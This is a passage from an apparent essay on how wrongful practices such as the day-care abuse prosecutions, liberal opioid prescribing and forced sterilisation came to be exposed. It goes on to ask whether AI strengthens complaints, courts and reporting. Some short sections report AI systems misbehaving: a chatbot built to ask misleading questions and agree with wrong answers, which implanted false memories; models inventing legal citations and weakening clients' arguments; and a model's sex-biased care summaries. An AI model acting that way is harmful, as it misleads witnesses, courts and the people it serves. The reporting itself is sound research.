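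Most of the clinicians' reports of ritual abuse came from a very small group of clinicians, each of whom claimed to have treated scores of victims. Counting patients rather than clinicians would therefore have suggested a nationwide pattern. Clinicians overwhelmingly believed the stories. In cases of supposedly recovered memory, Goodman and colleagues found that clinicians' belief in the ritual details rose with the number of bizarre features and was unrelated to the evidence.

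### Whether the correction went too far

The political scientist Ross Cheit thinks the accepted story of a national witch-hunt against hundreds of innocent defendants is itself largely false. In *The Witch-Hunt Narrative* (Cheit, 2014), which draws on fifteen years of research in trial records, he argues that journalists and defence experts ignored substantial evidence of abuse in many of the cases. The sociologist Nancy Whittier, who reviewed the book under the same title (Whittier, 2016), called it masterful. The National Center for Reason and Justice, which supports people it considers wrongly accused, also used the title *The Witch Hunt Narrative* for a piece accusing Cheit of blaming a conspiracy for what the group says was a real panic.

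In *A Response to Articles and Commentaries on The Witch-Hunt Narrative*, Cheit (2017) says that his critics promote "mythical numbers" of false convictions. He says the McMartin case began with credible evidence and the Keller case had even stronger medical evidence. The doctor who provided the medical evidence in the Keller case later withdrew his finding, but Cheit calls the retraction dubious and incomplete.

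Cheit is right that 60 exonerations do not establish hundreds of false convictions, and that an overturned verdict does not prove that nothing happened. Several of the McMartin jurors who acquitted Buckey said they believed someone had molested some of the children. But the 60 exonerations are real, and Cheit's evidence about how cases began cannot make the accounts that investigators produced later reliable. If a teacher had hurt one child at a nursery, bad interviews with the other thirty would have made that child's account hard to distinguish from the worthless ones. Suggestive questioning harms both innocent defendants and real victims because it pushes the likelihood ratio of every account towards 1.

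Goodman and her colleagues warned, with good reason, that the extreme claims increased the risk that people would disbelieve actual victims. *Wrongful Acquittals of Sexual Abuse* describes one of the effective ways defence lawyers encourage disbelief, which is to press a child for dates and numbers that children find hard to estimate. A six-year-old who cannot say how many times something happened may look unreliable to a jury, though few truthful six-year-olds could give a number.

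### Pain as the fifth vital sign

In the opioid case, the first witnesses were telling the truth. In 1973 the psychiatrists Richard Marks and Edward Sachar interviewed 37 hospital patients who were receiving narcotics for pain and found that nearly three-quarters were still in moderate or severe distress. Doctors had prescribed too little, partly because they overestimated the risk of addiction. A 1994 survey led by Charles Cleeland found that 42 per cent of outpatients with advanced cancer and pain were getting inadequate painkillers. Surgeons had only recently stopped operating on infants without proper anaesthesia. In 1990 a North Carolina jury awarded 15 million dollars to the family of Henry James, who had died of cancer in a nursing home where a nurse cut back his morphine for fear of addiction.

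These accounts were strong evidence that doctors undertreated pain, especially in the dying, but almost no evidence that a person with a bad back could safely take opioids for years. Patients would have suffered from undertreatment whether or not long-term opioids were safe, so the likelihood ratio of their testimony for the safety claim was close to 1. Campaigners moved from the first claim to the second, and few people noticed that the testimony supported only the first.

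The direct evidence of safety was thin. In 1980 Jane Porter and Hershel Jick published a five-sentence letter in the New England Journal of Medicine. Among 11,882 hospital patients who had received at least one narcotic, they found only four well-documented cases of addiction in people with no history of it. They did not report what happened after patients went home. The letter was cited so often that it looked like a body of research. In 2017 Canadian researchers found 608 later citations. Nearly three-quarters used the letter as evidence that addiction was rare, and about four-fifths failed to mention that the patients had been in hospital.

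In 1986 Russell Portenoy and Kathleen Foley reported on 38 patients who took opioids for chronic pain not caused by cancer. Only two, both with a history of drug abuse, became hard to manage. The study had no comparison group, and 14 of the 38 said their pain relief was inadequate. Three years later two doctors described a 17-year-old with leukaemia whose demands for drugs looked like addiction but, they thought, came from untreated pain. They called this "pseudoaddiction". The term may well have described that boy fairly, but it was dangerous as a general rule because a doctor who accepted it could read the signs of addiction as a reason to raise the dose.

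In 1995 James Campbell, the president of the American Pain Society, urged doctors to assess pain as seriously as the four vital signs. In 1998 the national federation of medical boards issued guidelines that reassured doctors who feared punishment for prescribing opioids. Veterans' hospitals adopted pain as the "fifth vital sign" the following year. In 2001 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, began requiring them to assess pain in all patients. Purdue, the maker of OxyContin, helped pay for the commission's educational material on pain. The public learned what Purdue's managers knew only through court documents that states and reporters later fought over.

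The Joint Commission's standard called for asking patients about pain, not for giving them opioids, and the Commission has correctly pointed out that opioid prescriptions had already been rising for a decade. Pharmacies filled about 76 million of them in 1991 and about 207 million in 2013, and company marketing probably contributed more to the increase than any hospital form. But the standard gave busy doctors a pain score to lower, and opioids lowered it quickly. It is unclear whether patients benefited much. Researchers who compared visits to a veterans' clinic before and after the fifth vital sign was introduced found no improvement in the treatment of pain.

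According to the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), overdose deaths involving prescription opioids rose from 3,442 in 1999 to 17,029 in 2017. By 2017, many of the dead had also taken illegal fentanyl, so prescriptions cannot account for all of that year's deaths. Roughly 800,000 people died from overdoses involving any opioid, including heroin and illegal fentanyl, between 1999 and 2023. Many of them never had a prescription, though a large share of those who turned to heroin in the 2000s had started with pills.

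In 2018 Erin Krebs and her colleagues published a year-long randomised trial in 240 veterans with chronic back, hip or knee pain. Opioids improved daily functioning no more than other painkillers did, and the veterans taking them ended up in slightly more pain than the others. The trial required no new technology, and someone could have run it before the campaign.

This correction also went too far. After the CDC advised caution in prescribing opioids in 2016, some doctors abruptly cut off patients who had taken them for years. In 2019 the FDA warned that this had led to withdrawal, uncontrolled pain and suicide.

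### Telling a sound signal from a false alarm

Whether sources are independent is easy to check but also easy to overlook. Thomas Clarkson's evidence against the slave trade came from seamen, a ship's surgeon, and muster rolls whose keepers had no wish to help him. One overeager person could not have produced all of it. The accounts of ten children questioned by one investigator are not independent in this way, nor are 608 citations of one letter.

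Yet people who have suffered a wrong sometimes need to compare their stories before they can describe it. Carmita Wood and the women she met in 1975 arrived at the idea of sexual harassment by talking to each other, which a strict defence lawyer might call contamination. But Wood had left her job and claimed unemployment benefits before the group met, so her conduct was already on record when the group supplied a name for what had happened to her. An investigator can keep accounts independent and still let people compare them later by first recording each person's account separately, in their own words.

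A claim also deserves more trust if it has passed a test it could have failed. Evelyn Hooker's judges might have picked out the gay men from their inkblot results, but they could not. Believers in satanic cults explained away every failed search by saying that a skilful cult would hide the bodies. How much a failed test should count against a claim depends on how often true claims would also fail it. Few abused three-year-olds can give a date, so a child's failure to give one is weak evidence against abuse. Hundreds of murders would almost certainly leave remains or a confession somewhere, so finding neither is strong evidence that the murders did not happen.

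The accused needs both a hearing and a full record of how the accusations came about. Michaels had a hearing that lasted nine months, but investigators had not taped about half of the earliest interviews and had destroyed some of their notes. The Kellers' lawyers never saw evidence that might have helped the defense. The opioid campaign had no defendant to speak up. Doctors who hesitated to prescribe were accused of "opiophobia", an irrational fear of opioids, and the patients with most reason to object had not yet become addicted.

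## Which signal came first and which one ended the practice

The American Academy of Pediatrics changed its advice on infant surgery about a year after a newspaper published Jill Lawson's story. After West Virginia sued Purdue over OxyContin, doctors took about fifteen years to stop prescribing opioids freely. Supporters of each view of how errors come to light have a favourite case, so it is fairer to compare the cases by what came first, what ended the practice and how long each step took.

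In the table, the first signal is the earliest evidence against a practice that reached people who could change it. Each year is followed by the channel most directly tied to it. For the two false alarms, the practice is what people did because they believed the alarm, which was giving juveniles mandatory life sentences without parole in one case and prosecuting carers based on suggestive interviews in the other. Years in brackets are alternatives that a historian could reasonably prefer. The lags are in years and use the first date given.

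| Practice | First public signal | Abandonment | Admission | Lag to abandonment | Lag to admission |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| British slave trade | 1787 (1762), testimony | 1807, testimony | 1806, testimony | 20 | 19 |
| Swedish sterilisation | 1947, ombudsman | 1976 (c. 1955), unclear | 1997 (1983), reporting | 29 | 50 |
| North Carolina sterilisation | 1933 (1973), courts | 1974, unclear | 2002, reporting | 41 | 69 |
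| Lobotomy | 1936, testimony | c. 1960 (1954), substitutes | 1996 in Norway, unclear | 24 | 60 |
| Infant surgery without anaesthesia | 1986, testimony | 1987 (c. 1995), testimony and statistics | 1987, testimony and statistics | 1 | 1 |
| Homosexuality as a diagnosis | 1957, statistics | 1973 (1987), testimony | 1973, testimony | 16 | 16 |
| Japanese leprosy isolation | c. 1947, statistics | c. 1970 (1996), substitutes | 1996 (2001), testimony | 23 | 49 |
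| Superpredator forecast | 1996, statistics | 2012 (2001), courts | 2001, statistics | 16 | 5 |
| Day-care prosecutions | 1984, reporting | 1994 (1998), courts | 1994 (2017), courts | 10 | 10 |
| Liberal opioid prescribing | 2001, courts | 2016 (2012), statistics | 2016 (2007), statistics | 15 | 15 |

### Disputed dates

North Carolina's dates need the most care. In February 1933 the state's Supreme Court struck down the 1929 sterilisation law because it gave people no notice or hearing. That objection was procedural, but so was the Swedish ombudsman's in 1947, and counting only one of them would be inconsistent. A historian could instead treat Nial Ruth Cox's lawsuit over her own sterilisation as the first signal. The lag to abandonment would then be one year, and North Carolina would look as quick as the paediatricians.

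The practice had almost died out before Cox sued. Kaelber, in *Eugenics/Sexual Sterilizations in North Carolina*, reports that operations fell from about 250 a year in 1963 to 6 in 1973. Kaelber dates the suit to 1967, in the middle of the decline, but the opinion of the United States District Court, E.D. North Carolina, in *Cox v. Stanton* (1974) gives the filing date as 12 July 1973. Sources also disagree about the date of the governor's apology. Nichols, in *Eugenics Board of North Carolina (1933–1977)*, places it in 2003, but AccessWDUN's *N.C. governor apologizes to sterilization victims* (2002) reported it on 13 December 2002.

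The date Sweden abandoned the practice depends on whether one counts to the new law or to the end of most compulsion. Läkartidningen's *Regering och riksdag var anmärkningsvärt passiva* (2000) reports that the official inquiry found most operations were voluntary from the mid-1950s. Counting to then would cut the lag from 29 years to about 8. Sweden abandoned only the compulsion. Sterilisation itself became more common after 1976, with about 166,000 operations in the next 21 years.

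*A Victim of Sweden's Pursuit of Perfection*, in the Los Angeles Times, describes the commission of 1997 as the Swedish government's first acknowledgement. That seems a better date for the admission than 1983, when the government first compensated a sterilised man. According to the Swedish government's report, ministers considered 38 claims between 1983 and 1997 and paid 17, in cases where officials had made formal errors under the law of the time. By paying, ministers admitted that officials had misapplied the law, but not that the law was wrong.

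Infant surgery has the shortest lags in the table, but 1987 may be too early a date for the end of the practice. *New techniques, new challenges* describes clinicians as slow to act on the research. *Neonatal pain perception, management and review of practises among medical workers* cites two surveys of anaesthetists, seven years apart. A minority in the earlier survey thought newborns felt no pain, but by the mid-1990s all the paediatric anaesthetists surveyed in Britain and Ireland thought newborns could feel it. Even if the practice ended as late as 1995, the lag of nine years would still be the shortest in the table.

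Most of the other disputes are about when a practice counts as finished. Until 1987, psychiatrists kept a diagnosis for people distressed by their homosexuality, and until 1996 Japan kept a leprosy law that it hardly used. American lobotomies began to fall steadily in 1954, but Swedish surgeons were still performing them in 1963, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Payments to Forcibly Sterilized Don't End Shame in Sweden*. The dispute over the slave trade is about which signal came first, because the Philadelphia Quaker Anthony Benezet published evidence against the trade in 1762, a quarter of a century before the London campaign.

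The date when the mistake about opioids was admitted depends on who was responsible for it. Purdue pleaded guilty to misbranding OxyContin in 2007. Nine years later, in 2016, the US surgeon general wrote to doctors that many of them had been wrongly taught that opioids were not addictive when prescribed for legitimate pain.

### Practices that ended quietly

In six of the ten rows, somebody responsible admitted the error by the time the practice ended. In the other four (the two sterilisation programmes, lobotomy and leprosy isolation), the admission came 21 to 36 years afterwards. The division is less clear if other dates are used. The gap for Swedish sterilisation shrinks to 7 years if the 1983 payment counts as an admission, and the gap for Japanese leprosy isolation disappears if isolation ended only with the 1996 repeal. The gaps for North Carolina's sterilisation programme and lobotomy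 are long on any reasonable dates.

This is likely because a practice can end with or without an argument. In June 1806 the House of Commons resolved that the slave trade was contrary to justice and humanity, and it used that resolution to justify the ban it passed the next year. The psychiatrists' vote in 1973 also both rejected the diagnosis and ended it. When a practice fades, nobody has to take a position on it. The Swedish parliament replaced its sterilisation law by a large majority, without discussing in any depth whether the old one had violated people's rights. Kerstin Hagenfeldt, a gynaecologist on the panel that later examined the programme, told the Los Angeles Times that before the change "people didn't discuss it".

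It is hard to say what ended the operations in North Carolina. The North Carolina Department of Natural and Cultural Resources' *Eugenics Board historical marker* (2023) mentions scholars who think that poor women's lack of access to birth control made state-funded sterilisation a workable alternative. If they are right, the spread of the contraceptive pill in the 1960s may have reduced the number of operations. That would support the substitute view, but the only evidence is that the timing fits.

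Once a practice has stopped, the people it harmed have to reopen the subject, and many would rather not. Carl-Gustaf Andrén, who led the Swedish inquiry, received a call from an 82-year-old woman whom doctors had sterilised at 18. She had married and adopted two daughters, and had never told her husband about the sterilisation. Governments also have a financial reason to keep quiet. When Sweden offered compensation, it said that other groups could not cite the payments as a precedent. The inquiry had named lobotomy patients as one group that might ask why they were treated differently.

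A gap of 21 to 36 years is about the length of a career, which fits the idea that institutions admit a mistake more easily once the people responsible have left. The Swedish inquiry noted that many politicians of the late 1990s had not been born when the compulsory operations took place. This is weak evidence, however, because most officials retire within thirty years anyway.

Newspapers prompted the admission in both sterilisation cases, although Wennerberg argues in *Sterilization and Propaganda* that what the Swedish articles reported "was not news in the proper sense". In North Carolina, Time's *Sterilized* had covered Cox's lawsuit in 1973, but no apology came until 2002. By then the officials responsible had left, and reporters had the board's own files on thousands of people, whereas Cox had had only her own account. We can't tell from one case which of these differences mattered.

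Courts are badly suited to condemning a practice that has already ended. Cox was 18 when a surgeon sterilised her, after a welfare worker had allegedly threatened to cut off her family's benefits. The district court ruled that her right to sue had expired on 26 September 1970, though she learned only that autumn that the operation was permanent. As Murray explains in *Abortion, Sterilization, and the Universe of Reproductive Rights*, an appeal court let her seek damages but not challenge the law, because the programme had effectively shut down. Nobody had challenged the programme successfully while it was running. A jury then found against her, and she settled with the surgeon for 7,000 dollars.

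### Whether any channel worked alone

No channel in the table clearly worked by itself. In North Carolina, a court acting alone may have made matters worse. In a 1933 ruling, the judges objected to how the state chose people for sterilisation. Two months later, the legislature passed a new law that provided the notice and hearings they had asked for and set up a Eugenics Board to run them. The *Final Report to the Governor of the State of North Carolina* (Governor's Task Force, 2012) counts 49 sterilisations before the ruling and about 7,500 after it.

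The other channels also failed when they had little help. Evelyn Hooker's study, José Sobral Cid's warning about lobotomy and Japan's leprosy drug all failed for years. Chlorpromazine comes closest to an exception, since hospitals gave up lobotomy soon after they got the drug, but criticism had probably already stopped the operation from spreading. The Swedish ombudsman's complaint may be another exception. The inquiry thought the complaint might have contributed substantially to a sharp fall in sterilisations at institutions in the early 1950s, which happened without any change in the law. But the inquiry also attributed some of the fall to a 1950 scandal over sterilisations at an institution called Bodaborg, which newspapers and politicians debated widely.

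This pattern fits Sauer's argument that moral progress has several drivers, including new knowledge, social movements and technology, and that these produce lasting gains when the right institutions take them up. But the table gives the argument little support, because a historian can nearly always find several channels at work over twenty or thirty years. In that time, newspapers will usually print something, somebody will sue and a new treatment will appear.

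### What made the fast reversals fast

Only infant surgery without adequate anesthesia and the day-care prosecutions ended within ten years of the first signal. The psychiatric diagnosis also qualifies if we count from the protests of 1970, since the trustees voted three years later. In all three cases, researchers had tested something that defenders had to take seriously by their own standards: newborns' stress hormones, blind ratings of personality tests, and children's memory under suggestive questioning. Statistics, in the broad sense that includes experiments, were therefore present in every fast reversal, but they were also present in slow ones.

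Infant surgery was also easier to change for other reasons. Anaesthetists already had drugs they could use safely on newborns, so surgeons could change their practice without giving up any operations. Reporters and readers believed Lawson, a bereaved mother who was hard to suspect of an ulterior motive. A few professional bodies set the standard that hospitals were expected to follow, so critics had only a few committees to persuade.

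Each of the slower cases lacked at least one of these advantages. The slave trade's opponents had one Parliament to persuade and witnesses much of the public believed, but the planters did not accept that wage labour could replace slaves. Japan had an effective drug and a single national law, but parliament overrode the patients who protested. Opioid prescribers had other painkillers that worked about as well for chronic pain, but hundreds of thousands of doctors had to change their habits. Nearly every state had its own harsh laws for juveniles, which helps explain why those laws lasted eleven years after John DiIulio admitted his forecast was wrong.

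This explanation fits the cases better than any single channel does, but that is unsurprising. The conditions come from the one very fast case, and anyone who looks for a missing condition in each slow case will probably find one. The conditions would be more convincing if they predicted the speed of reversals that weren't used to identify them.

### Why ten cases cannot settle the question

Each of the six channels can be present or absent in a case, which gives 64 possible combinations, but the table has only ten rows, so many different theories will fit it perfectly. Each case was also chosen because it illustrates some channel and because somebody eventually exposed the error. The cases are not fully independent either, since American states and Sweden drew on the same eugenic ideas.

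With only ten cases, chance could hide a strong effect. Suppose a channel doubles the probability of a reversal within twenty years, from 30 to 60 per cent, and five of the ten cases have that channel. About one time in four, those five would show no more fast reversals than the other five, and the channel would appear to have no effect.

A fair sample would select practices without regard to how they ended. American sterilisation laws are a good place to start, because 33 states passed them and stopped using them at different times. Most abandoned their programmes or laws after the Second World War, when North Carolina's programme was still growing. Researchers could record, for each state and year, whether victims had sued, newspapers had investigated, anyone had published outcomes or contraception had become easier to get, then test whether states were more likely to stop in the years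 after one of these events. Programmes still running at the end of the study would stay in the sample and count as not yet ended. Whoever records the events should not know when each state stopped, or they will search harder for a lawsuit in the years just before.

Studying sterilisation laws would still miss errors that nobody has noticed and attacks on sound practices. To cover those, researchers could take every practice that somebody petitioned a parliament to abolish in a given year, or every treatment in an old medical textbook, and follow each one forward in time. Most would probably prove harmless or useful. The researchers could then calculate each channel's likelihood ratio by comparing the share of harmful practices condemned through it with the share of sound ones.

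## Whether AI strengthens testimony, courts and reporting

All ten practices in the table had ended by 2016, six years before OpenAI released ChatGPT. They can't show what happens when people use AI to write complaints, read court files and summarise the news.

Much depends on how much work it takes to produce evidence, for example by writing a complaint or searching a file, and how much it takes to check whether that evidence is true. AI has made text and images, true or false, very easy to produce. It has also made some kinds of checking easier, but not others. A computer can look up in a second whether a court ever decided a particular case, but no database records what a welfare worker said to a frightened teenager in her kitchen.

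Suppose an ombudsman receives 100 true complaints and 10 false ones a month and has enough staff to investigate 100, chosen at random. About 91 of the true complaints get an investigation. AI then helps another 100 people with real grievances to complain, and helps others send 1,000 false complaints. The ombudsman still investigates 100, but only about 17 of those are true. Although twice as many people have reported a real wrong, fewer than a fifth as many get an investigation. To investigate every complaint, the staff would have to work about twelve times as fast.

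### Help with writing a complaint

AI could strengthen testimony by helping the many people who have a real grievance but cannot state it in a form that officials accept. India's National Consumer Helpline registered about 108,000 complaints a month in 2023–24. *Grahak-Nyay* (2025), which presents a chatbot to help people file complaints, explains that agencies often reject them because the person chose the wrong jurisdiction or missed a legal requirement.

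The best evidence that AI helps comes from the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, an American agency that forwards complaints about banks and lenders to the companies. Shin, Kim and Shin (2026), in *The adoption and efficacy of large language models*, ran 1,134,512 complaints from 2015 to 2024 through a program that detects AI writing, and counted a complaint as AI-written only if it scored 99 per cent or more. The share of such complaints rose from almost nothing before ChatGPT to 9.8 per cent in March 2024, rising first in areas where many people speak a language other than English at home. Companies offered money or some other relief in 49.3 per cent of the AI-written cases, against 39.9 per cent of those probably written by people.

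The people who used ChatGPT may have differed from those who did not, so the gap doesn't show what AI contributed. Shin and his colleagues therefore looked for local conditions that would affect whether a person used AI but would not otherwise affect the company's decision. They chose internet access and the share of people who speak another language at home, and estimated that AI raised the chance of relief by 6.9 percentage points. Before ChatGPT existed, neither measure predicted who got relief. This supports the method, though something else may have changed in those areas after 2022. The results also suggest that people who used AI would otherwise have done worse than average.

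Three experiments tested whether wording alone affects how willing people are to compensate a complainant. In the first, ChatGPT edited 20 real complaints to make them clearer, more coherent or more professional without changing the facts. About 300 people rated how likely they would be to offer compensation, on a scale from 1 to 7, and rated the edited versions 0.31 points higher. People who had worked in finance gave almost the same result. When the edited and original complaints were equally long, the difference fell to 0.17. In a pilot study, complaints that companies had paid scored about 0.53 points higher than complaints they had refused. Editing therefore raised ratings by roughly a third to three-fifths of the gap between paid and refused complaints.

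Companies seem to have been rewarding well-written complaints, and AI gives that advantage to people who lacked it. But AI editing would presumably help false complaints as much as true ones. The advantage may also shrink as more people use AI. *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society* (2025) covers 687,241 complaints to the same agency up to August 2024. By then, AI had helped write roughly 18 per cent of the text.

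Better-written complaints have not led banks to pay out more often overall. In *From Complaint Narratives to Monetary Relief*, Wang, Zhu and Chen (2026) found that the share of complaints about current and savings accounts that ended in a payment generally fell between 2018 and 2026. At JPMorgan Chase it fell from 35–45 per cent to below 15 per cent. The decline began before ChatGPT was released and continued afterwards, so AI neither started nor stopped it. Of the recorded details they tested, including the issue and the state, the company that received the complaint was the best predictor of the outcome.

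Shin and his colleagues suggest that regulators build writing help into their complaint forms and audit whether companies treat similar facts alike. Such audits will matter more if companies let AI models decide complaints. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026) examines such decisions, using prompts that ask the model about how a complaint is written and tell it not to judge whether the complaint is justified.

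### False accounts and doubted ones

AI could make invented accounts as easy to produce as true ones. In June 2026 Josh Richman of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, wrote on Techdirt about a site called News-USA Today that had quoted five nonexistent EFF experts in two months. The EFF could easily check the names because it knows whom it employs, but a reader has no comparable way to check an invented quotation from an unnamed hospital patient.

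Readers cannot rely on style either. In six experiments published in 2023, Maurice Jakesch, Jeffrey Hancock and Mor Naaman asked 4,600 people whether a person or an AI model had written personal profiles, such as those on dating sites. The participants did little better than chance. A vivid, well-organised account used to be slight evidence that the writer had witnessed the events described. If anyone can produce such an account in seconds, that evidence becomes weaker.

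People can also dismiss a true account as fake. Kaylyn Jackson Schiff, Daniel Schiff and Natália Bueno studied this in experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. Participants were shown reports of real scandals, followed by a response in which the politician involved falsely called the report misinformation. This response won back some support when people had read about the scandal, but had little effect when they had seen it on video. The experiments took place before convincing fake videos were common, so video may now be less effective against such false denials. The experiments concerned politicians, but a hospital or an employer has the same reason to call a true accusation fake.

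AI can mislead a witness too. Samantha Chan and her colleagues (2024) showed 200 people a video of a robbery, then had a chatbot question some of them. The chatbot asked misleading questions and agreed with wrong answers. The people it questioned formed more than three times as many false memories as people who weren't questioned, and 1.7 times as many as people who answered the same misleading questions in a written survey. The false memories were still there a week later. The researchers designed the chatbot to mislead, so the study doesn't show that ordinary chatbots have this effect. But the interviewers in the day-care cases also praised the answers they expected, and an agreeable chatbot could reinforce false answers in the same way with millions of people.

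### The limit on arXiv submissions

The website arXiv, where researchers post papers before a journal has reviewed them, shows what happens when submissions grow faster than the capacity to check them. Volunteers screen out papers that do not meet basic standards. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that arXiv received 20,569 papers in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 papers generated almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five papers.

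On 1 October 2026 arXiv limited everyone to two submissions a month, with no more than three active at a time. Before then, the time it takes to write a paper had kept most people's submissions low, so arXiv's volunteers had to restrain only the few who submitted far more than others. Boboris calls the new limit a stopgap while arXiv improves its screening. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, said a fairly small share of authors was sending many poor papers, which could delay good ones by days or weeks (quoted in Gault 2026).

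A limit per author is a sensible answer to that problem, but it did not reduce total submissions at first. According to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026), arXiv received about 42,000 papers in October. One month is too short to judge the policy. Still, a limit per author cannot hold down the total if enough new authors submit.

Prachee Avasthi objects that how much science reaches the public record now depends on the volunteers' time rather than on how much is being done. Avasthi (2026) also points out that rejected papers count towards the limit. This does hold back a productive and careful researcher. But the volunteers' time limited arXiv before October too, and the shortage then delayed everyone whose paper sat in the queue.

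An ombudsman could adopt a similar limit more easily, since few people have three separate grievances a month. It would be hard, though, to confirm that each complainant is a real person without exposing those who need anonymity, as John Fryer did when he addressed his fellow psychiatrists in a mask. Since January 2026, arXiv has also required new authors to get an endorsement from an established author. This saves the volunteers work, but a similar rule would be worse for testimony than a limit, because it would put outsiders in the position of Mary Prince, whose readers wanted a white woman to vouch for her scars.

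### Summaries and private confidences

An inspector who reads a summary of 500 patients' comments most needs to know about the three who say a nurse hit them. A good summary of the typical comment would leave them out. Yusen Zhang and colleagues (2024) tested summaries of reviews, debates and other texts in which people disagreed, and found that AI models often failed to represent each side in proportion. People who summarized the same material often failed too, so AI may be repeating an old fault on a larger scale.

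In a 2025 study, Sam Rickman of the London School of Economics took care records for 617 older people, changed only the sex of the person described, and asked AI models to summarise both versions. Google's Gemma described the men's health problems in more serious terms than the women's, but Meta's Llama 3 showed no such difference. A council could therefore have avoided the problem by testing the models before using one. Staff reading summaries one at a time would probably not have noticed it, because each looked reasonable.

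Developers can also design a system to keep minority views. In 2024 researchers at Google DeepMind had an AI model draft statements for groups of British people who disagreed about politics, then revise them after members criticised them. Participants preferred the model's statements to a human mediator's 56 per cent of the time, and the revisions gave extra weight to dissenters' criticisms. But these participants could object to the drafts because they saw them, and patients rarely see the summary that an inspector reads.

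Some people may also tell a chatbot what happened to them and tell nobody else. Many people confide in chatbots. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that more than a million people a week had conversations with ChatGPT that showed signs of suicidal planning. It is much less clear whether this replaces talking to other people. In a four-week trial with 981 participants, those who used a chatbot most also socialised less, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

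A chatbot could have told Carmita Wood in 1974 that her complaint was legitimate and which agency to send it to. Today it would also give her the term "sexual harassment". But Wood learned that the experience was common by meeting other women who had had it. If each of them had confided in a chatbot instead, the company running it might have held all their stories without anyone comparing them.

AI has probably strengthened testimony where an institution knows who is complaining and has to reply. The complaint studies support this fairly well, although they measure whether individuals got relief, not whether a general wrong was exposed. AI has more likely weakened testimony where strangers try to convince the public. Confidence in this should be low, because the experiments tested profiles, politicians and a staged robbery, not real victims speaking in public.

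### Reading the files

Lawyers who win access to an institution's documents through discovery may not have time to read them. A large company can hand over more than its opponent can read. Purdue's 30 million documents, for example, would take one person centuries to read.

Lawyers were using software to help review documents before ChatGPT. A lawyer marks some documents as relevant or irrelevant, and a program learns from those choices and ranks the rest. In 2011 Maura Grossman and Gordon Cormack found that such methods could match or beat having lawyers read every document, while requiring people to read only about 2 per cent of them. An American judge approved the approach the following year in *Da Silva Moore v. Publicis Groupe*. Newer language models can work from written instructions, such as a request for any letter in which a manager discusses addiction.

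Lawyers can check this work with little effort by sampling the documents the program rejected. If they read 300 chosen at random and find nothing relevant, they can be about 95 per cent confident that less than 1 per cent of the rejected documents are relevant. But if the program rejected 10 million documents, that could still leave almost 100,000 relevant ones, including a letter that would prove the case.

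An institution that receives a demand for documents searches its own files first and decides what it must hand over, so a dishonest one can also use AI to find the damaging letters before anyone else does. But AI makes searching less expensive, so it is harder for the institution to object that the demand would cost too much to meet.

### Filings without lawyers

In 2022 the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, estimated that poor Americans got too little legal help or none for 92 per cent of their serious civil legal problems. Chatbots offer some of these Americans help they could not otherwise afford, but have also led users to cite cases that do not exist.

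Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a public database of court decisions about AI hallucinations in legal filings. It had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026 (Robert 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people who represented themselves, but more than 800 involve lawyers (Hicks 2026, *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records*). The database gained 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 in the first seven or eight weeks of the fourth.

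Charlotin credits better AI models for most of the decline and does not think the total is large. The decline is probably real, since the fourth quarter would end at about 200 if the pace held, though he may still find older decisions he missed. The trend in Britain is the opposite, on a smaller scale. The barrister Matthew Lee had recorded 76 confirmed or suspected British cases by 3 September (*76 UK Cases of AI Hallucinated/False Citations*, 2026) and 100 by 28 October (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026). Some of that rise may be due to judges and lawyers looking harder.

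Trained lawyers make the same mistake. *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior Crown prosecutor cited an imaginary precedent to the High Court. The newspaper understood that the precedent had come from an AI answer to an internet search.

Invented cases are the easiest citation errors to catch. A free tool from the Free Law Project, a charity, compares citations with more than 18 million in its records. Finding out whether a later court has overturned a real case usually takes a paid service. To find out whether a brief misdescribes a real case, somebody has to read the case. After their opponents complained of invented quotations, lawyers in a Delaware dispute filed a corrected brief that removed the quotation marks but kept the false descriptions of the cases, according to Brinsa (2026) in *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*.

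Weak arguments are the hardest errors to catch. Hicks cites tests in which even the best models sometimes conceded points their client did not need to give up, or dropped strong arguments from earlier filings. A brief with these flaws can look normal. Carrie Buck's lawyer also filed a brief that left out her best arguments, and it took almost sixty years for anyone to prove what he had done. An AI model can fail a client in the same way without a corrupt motive, and some clients cannot afford a second opinion.

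### Fabricated evidence and chat logs

American courts set a low bar for showing that a recording is genuine. Under Rule 901 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, the side offering the recording needs only enough evidence for a reasonable jury to find that it is what that side claims. Testimony such as "that is my boss's voice" is usually enough, and the jury decides whether to believe it. The low bar made sense when forging a convincing voice took skill and money.

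The federal judiciary's advisory committee on evidence has drafted a rule for deepfakes (realistic images or recordings made with AI). A party challenging an item would first have to present enough evidence for a jury to find that it was fabricated. The party offering the item would then have to prove that it was more likely genuine than not. The committee chose in 2025 to keep the draft in reserve, because few deepfakes had yet reached the courts. Requiring the challenger to present evidence first is important for victims, because otherwise a wealthy defendant could force every claimant to hire an expert just by alleging fakery.

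A separate proposal, Rule 707, covers evidence openly identified as machine-made, such as an AI program's analysis of why a patient died. If no expert witness presents the analysis, it would have to meet the same reliability standards as an expert's opinion. The judiciary published the proposal for comment in August 2025, and on the usual timetable it would take effect in December 2027 at the earliest.

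Judges can act against faked evidence without new rules. In September 2025 a California judge dismissed *Mendones v. Cushman & Wakefield*, a housing case, after concluding that the plaintiffs had submitted AI-made video of a witness. She noticed the speaker's flat voice and mismatched mouth movements. A better forgery would not have had those flaws, so the case is little help in estimating how many fakes courts miss.

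Chat logs are a newer kind of evidence, and they are useful because people write them at the time, before a lawsuit can influence what they say. After Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025, his parents found months of conversations with ChatGPT on his phone. Without these logs, they might never have known they had grounds to sue. They sued OpenAI that August and based their case on the logs. OpenAI denies that it caused his death.

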